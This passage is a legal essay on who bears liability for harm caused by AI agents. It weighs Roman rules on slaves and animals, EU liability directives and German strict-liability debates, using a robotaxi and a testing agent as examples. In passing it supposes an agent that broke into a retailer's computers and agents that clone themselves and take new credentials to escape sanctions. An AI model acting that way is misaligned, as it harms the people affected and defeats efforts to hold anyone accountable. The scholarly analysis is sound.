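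Cursi's history of the later law is also disputable. Deibel reads Pothier as making a master liable for what a servant does in the work entrusted to him, and connects this with the idea that whoever profits from others should bear the harm those others cause. Pothier's treatise supports this reading, since it holds masters liable even when they could not have prevented the wrong. The French Code civil of 1804 likewise did not let employers escape liability by proving that they could not have prevented the harm, though it gave parents this defence. Cursi's account of a rebuttable presumption therefore fits the rule for parents much better than the rule for employers. Meyer derives an irrebuttable presumption of employer negligence from the 1945 South African case *Feldman v Mall*. At least one Roman-Dutch system thus kept, or revived, the kind of presumption that Cursi says Pothier displaced.

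This difference would decide the outcome in the second version of the example. If the law presumed, without allowing rebuttal, that the testing firm had supervised its agent badly, the retailer would recover its million rand. If the firm could rebut the presumption, it would use the two engineers' checks as evidence and owe nothing.

### The directive that failed and the one that passed

The European Commission proposed two liability directives on 28 September 2022. The AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, while the revised Product Liability Directive concerned strict liability for defective products.

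The first proposal's rebuttable presumption mainly concerned causation. Under Article 4, the claimant had to establish the defendant's fault, meaning the breach of a duty intended to prevent that kind of damage, and show that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could presume a breach if a defendant refused to comply.

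Cursi asks whether these presumptions concealed a form of strict liability. They did not for a careful defendant who cooperated with the court. The presumption could have helped the retailer after the misconfigured test, because the firm had made a mistake that could be proved. In the second version, there was no fault to connect with the agent's behaviour. However, the proposal left open a later stage in which the EU would consider strict liability and compulsory insurance for some AI systems.

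That stage never came, because the Commission abandoned the proposal. It announced its plan to do so on 11 February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Cursi's article appeared in 2026 but does not mention the withdrawal, as it reproduces a talk she gave on 7 May 2024. Meyer's article, published on 31 December 2024, treated the proposal as part of the European model that South Africa should adopt. Claims based on fault now depend on each member state's own tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in a summary updated in January 2026.

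The Product Liability Directive did pass, and Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* dates its adoption to October 2024. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, with the help of some presumptions, but does not have to prove fault. Meyer, who describes the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024, notes that manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain responsible if it causes damage. They can also be liable for defects in updates that they control. The EU has thus adopted strict liability for defective software, in line with the general movement that Cursi saw, but it kept the requirement of a defect, which Deibel wanted to drop.

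The new directive would not help the retailer even if the whole incident had happened in Europe. It protects natural persons, not companies, and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. An agent still in internal testing may also not yet count as a product on the market. The retailer would have to rely on national law. If that law required fault and the testing firm had been careful, the retailer would bear the loss.

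## Do the Roman rules on slaves and animals fit AI better?

Under a fault rule, a testing firm that took all reasonable care owes the retailer nothing. A Roman owner who was just as careful could still have to pay if his slave was careless or his ox bolted. The Roman rules on slaves and animals therefore look promising for AI, but most writers who use them began with the rules on a slave's business debts, which did not cover accidents.

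### A fund behind each agent

In *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (SCL, 2008), the technology lawyer Andrew Katz asked who is liable, and up to what amount, when a software agent that buys and sells online makes a binding contract. Making the owner pay everything works for a simple agent with tight instructions. It works less well if a programming error makes the agent pay far too much, since the sellers may have noticed that something was wrong. An exchange can settle such problems in an agreement among its members, but then only members can trade.

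Katz borrowed the cap on liability from the peculium. An owner could register an agent and set aside a fund for it, which a bank or insurer would guarantee. The owner would then owe the agent's trading partners no more than the fund. The register would show who owned the agent, how large the fund was and how much of it earlier deals might still use up. Anyone who used an unregistered agent would be strictly liable for whatever it did. Creditors would do better under this scheme than under the Roman one, in which the master first deducted what his slave owed him. Katz wondered how outsiders had learned the size of a peculium, and what had stopped a master from emptying it before judgment.

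The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo compared robots with Roman slaves in 2011 and, in a 2013 book, considered giving robots a "digital peculium". In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo (2018) separates this idea from legal personhood. A Roman slave could create debts payable from a fund, the peculium, without being a legal person, and the European Union acted for almost two decades without legal personality.

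The distinction had become urgent in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The philosopher Luciano Floridi criticised the idea that year in a *Financial Times* article headlined "Roman law offers a better guide to robot rights than sci-fi". Cursi names Floridi's article as one of the first to connect robots with slaves who depended on a master. The Commission did not mention electronic persons when it set out its approach to AI in April 2018.

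Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (2018), compares the peculium with possible rules for an autonomous taxi. Izumo concludes that a robot could have its own fund without personhood, and that lawmakers could reuse Roman rules without upsetting the existing legal system. The fund would be an interim arrangement for robots that are not yet fully autonomous.

German law may be less accommodating than Izumo suggests. Forster and Rieder (2021) explain in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* that the German Civil Code allows only those who can hold rights to make valid contracts, whereas Roman law separated the two capacities. An owner could avoid this difficulty by treating the agent as a tool for making his own contracts, but the more autonomous the agent is, the harder it is to say that its offers express the owner's will. Forster and Rieder therefore prefer to give robots a limited legal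 capacity.

### More than one remedy

The peculium was only part of the Roman scheme. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, count six remedies against the master, all for contracts, and argue that AI also needs several rules working together. A master was fully liable for contracts within a slave's appointment as shop manager. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that an AI system's owner could likewise be fully liable for the tasks the system was meant to perform, while liability for anything else might pass to its producer or programmer.

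They use another remedy when a person and an AI system work so closely together that nobody can tell which caused a loss. A Roman master paid for whatever his slave's contract had brought him. Similarly, an owner who profits from the joint work would compensate the victim and then try to recover the money from the producer or programmer.

Heine and Quintavalla's boldest suggestion is that when pricing systems learn to collude, for example in selling flights, the owners of all the colluding systems should pay into a pool, which a court would divide among the victims. They model this on the *actio tributoria*, which made a master share part of the peculium with his slave's other creditors. Their proposal goes well beyond the Roman remedy, which divided one slave's trading stock and did not collect money from several masters. The passengers would also be claiming for an illegal overcharge rather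 than an unpaid debt.

Heine and Quintavalla also draw on a dispute about which of the praetor's remedies came first. Most specialists think that he began with unlimited liability and added the capped remedies later, but Luuk de Ligt has argued for the reverse. Heine and Quintavalla leave the question open, but point out that lawmakers face the same choice. Lawmakers who start from the owner's interests will begin with a cap and let him experiment, while those who start from the interests of the people who deal with him will begin with full liability. In Rome, though, those people had chosen to do business with the slave.

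### A pedestrian who made no contract

Suppose a company runs an autonomous taxi worth 400,000 rand and has registered a fund of 200,000 rand for it. A charging station that gives the taxi credit can check how much of the fund is already committed and demand cash if too little is left. If the station ends up 50,000 rand short, it took a risk that it could have allowed for in its prices.

The taxi then knocks down a pedestrian, whose medical costs and lost wages come to 900,000. She had no chance to check the register or bargain with the taxi. If the cap applies to her claim too, she bears at least 700,000 of the loss herself. The fund gave the charging station a reason to trade with the taxi, but it would only limit what she can recover. Roman law did not use the peculium to cap a claim like hers.

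That criticism is an inference from the Roman rules, and it affects some proposals more than others. Katz dealt only with contracts, and expected an exception to the cap where dangerous goods caused death or injury. Heine and Quintavalla leave harm outside contracts to insurance. In 2011 Pagallo suggested that an owner's liability for accidents might also be limited to the robot's fund plus any compulsory insurance. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a "digital peculium" as money in escrow, registered capital or insurance against whatever damage an agent may cause. It does not separate contract debts from accidents. With a large enough insurance policy, the pedestrian would be paid in full regardless of what the peculium held.

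Joanna Bryson and two co-authors warned that people would use robots with legal personhood to avoid liability, and that the robots would run out of money. Pagallo replies that this is an argument against personhood, not against funds or insurance. He thinks whether such arrangements keep AI accountable is an empirical question that governments can study in special test zones like the one Japan set up in Tsukuba in 2011. But if the fund is empty, the pedestrian goes unpaid whether or not the taxi is a legal person. Cursi similarly warns that electronic personhood might limit victims to the machine's fund and let the people who would otherwise have paid escape liability.

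### Noxal liability and insurance

Noxal liability covered harm to strangers, and Deibel calls compulsory insurance for AI a "direct analogy" with it. The insurance cap would probably depend on the AI system's market value or the financial benefit it brings, much as a slave's value limited what his master could lose.

A ceiling based on market value would still leave the pedestrian 500,000 short, because the taxi is worth only 400,000. The gap could be far wider with software, since an agent that costs a few hundred rand can do a million rand of damage. Compulsory motor insurance avoids this problem because it doesn't tie the minimum cover to the price of the car. The Roman cap is also hard to reconcile with Deibel's own reason for making manufacturers liable, which is that they can prevent harm most cheaply. A manufacturer that never has to pay more than the price of one product has less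 reason to prevent expensive accidents. Insurance can pay victims well by spreading losses over many policyholders, which noxal liability did not do.

Noxal liability also depended on the slave's fault, so a rule that copied it faithfully would require the pedestrian to prove something comparable about the taxi. Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge this problem and suggest that courts could look for "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour" instead. A court can identify a mistake by asking whether a competent driver would have seen the pedestrian and braked. But unpredictability is a poor test, because a surprising manoeuvre may be the safest one available, and predictable behaviour can be dangerous, as when a taxi consistently fails to detect people in dark clothing.

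Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose more detailed tests. Courts would use an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care, respectively. In the taxi's case, the evidence might show that it gave too much weight to arriving on time, or that it predicted the pedestrian would step out and did not slow down. Mukherjee and Chang would use this evidence to trace responsibility to developers, deployers and users, and they do not treat the machine itself as culpable. A court could perhaps use the same evidence for a modern noxal claim, but it would still need a standard of competence, because the taxi might drive better than most people but worse than a rival company's taxi.

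### What would the owner hand over?

Katz speculated in a footnote that a person harmed by a robot might have the right to take ownership of it. This could work for the taxi, because the pedestrian could sell it for 400,000 and the company would actually lose it.

Surrender makes much less sense for the agent that broke into the retailer's computers. The testing firm could hand over a copy and keep using its own, while the retailer would receive a hacking tool that it may not want and may be unable to sell. Leibo and colleagues, discussing how to enforce sanctions, point out that an agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as some companies close and reopen under another name to escape their debts. Copying also undermines surrender, which worked in Rome because a master who gave up a slave no longer had him.

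It is also unclear what would count as the wrongdoer, because thousands of copies of one AI model may be running at once. If the wrongdoer is the single copy that did the damage, the cap is close to nothing because the copy is worth close to nothing. If it is the underlying model, the developer may have invested billions in it and would always rather pay the retailer's million than give it up, so the cap would never matter. Roman lawyers did not face this choice. These are inferences from how software works, and a legislator could change this by making something about an agent scarce. Leibo and colleagues discuss giving agents permanent identities, each with large sums of money attached, so that an agent could not start again under a new name.

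They also consider agents whose owner has died or cannot be found. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its core software. It would use the money to compensate the victim, and could sell the software for the same purpose if somebody wanted to buy it. Even without a buyer, taking the software out of use could prevent further harm.

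### The comparison with animals

The *actio de pauperie* required no fault in the owner or the animal, so if a similar rule applied to AI, there would be no need to find fault in a machine. Under such a rule, even a firm that tested its AI carefully could be liable.

German lawyers have debated a modern version of this idea. Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes an animal's keeper strictly liable if the animal kills or injures someone or damages property, and some writers want to extend the rule to AI. Forster and Rieder argue that courts cannot do this by analogy, since German case law treats strict liability as an exception to the fault principle. Gerhard Wagner agrees, while Johannes Hager thinks courts may draw individual analogies.

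In 2019, Herbert Zech considered an analogy with section 833 possible but rejected it because of the section's second sentence and because private users have too little control over AI. The second sentence lets the keeper of a working domestic animal escape liability by proving that he took proper care. If courts applied the whole section to AI, the result would seem the wrong way round, because a delivery company could presumably rely on this defence while a householder would be strictly liable for a robot lawnmower he cannot control.

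Legislators could instead write a new rule modelled on section 833, but scholars disagreed about that too. Forster and Rieder list Peter Bräutigam, Thomas Klindt and Olaf Sosnitza in favour, Susanne Horner and Markus Kaulartz as hesitant, and Georg Borges and Malte Grützmacher against.

Section 833 would help the retailer little even if a German court extended it. The section does not cover purely financial loss, and because the firm used its agent for business, it could try to avoid liability by proving that it had been careful. Roman law was stricter in that it did not allow this defence for working animals.

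Applying the Roman rule would also require deciding what behaviour is natural for a machine. A driverless taxi that suddenly swerves onto the pavement resembles a normally quiet ox that bolts. The agent that broke into the retailer's computers is more like a bear, because it was built to break into computers. For such agents, the aediles' edict on keeping dangerous animals near public roads seems a better model than the rule on oxen, because it makes people liable for choosing to keep something dangerous where it can reach others.

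A legislator who adopted either rule would have to decide who the keeper is. The owner of an ox could tie it up or train it. A person who buys an autonomous car has much less influence over how it drives, and the developer may be able to change its behaviour overnight with an update. Holding the manufacturer liable, as Deibel argues for, fits this division of control better than either Roman rule, since an ox has no manufacturer. Pagallo doubted in 2011 that one comparison would suit every robot, and thought that some might need rules like those for parents or employers.

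### Objections to the comparison with slaves

Cursi argues that the likeness between slaves and machines is superficial, because a machine is a thing that can behave somewhat like a person, while a slave was a person to whom Roman jurists applied the law of things. The jurists judged a slave's conduct by his own intent or negligence. The master's liability arose from his power over his household, which included his free children, and not from his ownership of the slave. A father could surrender a son who had done damage just as he could surrender a slave. In her view, a rule that depended on the patriarchal Roman family cannot explain liability for machines today.

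Heine and Quintavalla accept that slaves were human and that this affected the incentives the law could give them. But they argue that the underlying problem is the same, because a master and the user of an AI system both depend on decisions they cannot fully predict or supervise. This argument is a good defence of the peculium, since a fund can pay a creditor no matter who ran up the debt. It is a weaker defence of noxal liability, which depended on the slave's own fault. Cursi's example of the son also counts against Deibel's argument that AI, like the slave, will be both person and thing, because fathers were liable in the same way for their sons, who were not things.

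The moral objection is that nobody should take slave law as a guide to anything. Chesterman (2026) discusses Katz and Pagallo in *From Slaves to Synths?* and remarks that long-discarded laws on slavery are "not the strongest case" for a new legal structure. He also warns that equating AI with oppressed people may trivialise the achievement of human rights, since machines only simulate feelings that slaves really had. Deibel anticipates the criticism, calling slavery immoral in antiquity and today, recalling the torture and sexual exploitation of Roman slaves, and denying that the analogy defends slavery. Pagallo likewise says he does not recommend adopting any Roman solution.

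These disclaimers answer the charge that the comparison approves of slavery, but some of the rules are hard to separate from slavery. In defending the noxal cap, Gaius puts a market price on a human being and accepts that his owner may settle a debt by handing him over. A legislator who wants to cap liability for AI needs a different justification, such as encouraging useful services, and has to explain why the injured pedestrian should bear part of the cost.

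A more practical objection is that lawmakers do not need Roman law to set up a fund. Cursi notes that a fund for victims can exist without electronic personhood, and it can exist without the peculium too. Chesterman would require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security, and says companies could be formed for AI systems if necessary. Deibel cites a 2018 United Kingdom act that brought the driver and the automated vehicle under a single insurance policy.

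This would not trouble Heine and Quintavalla, since they treat Roman law as a "stock of knowledge" and not as a blueprint. They take from it the idea that different dealings may need different remedies. That advice is sound but general. A legislator can't use it to work out how much insurance the taxi company should carry, because that depends on how often such taxis injure people and how badly.
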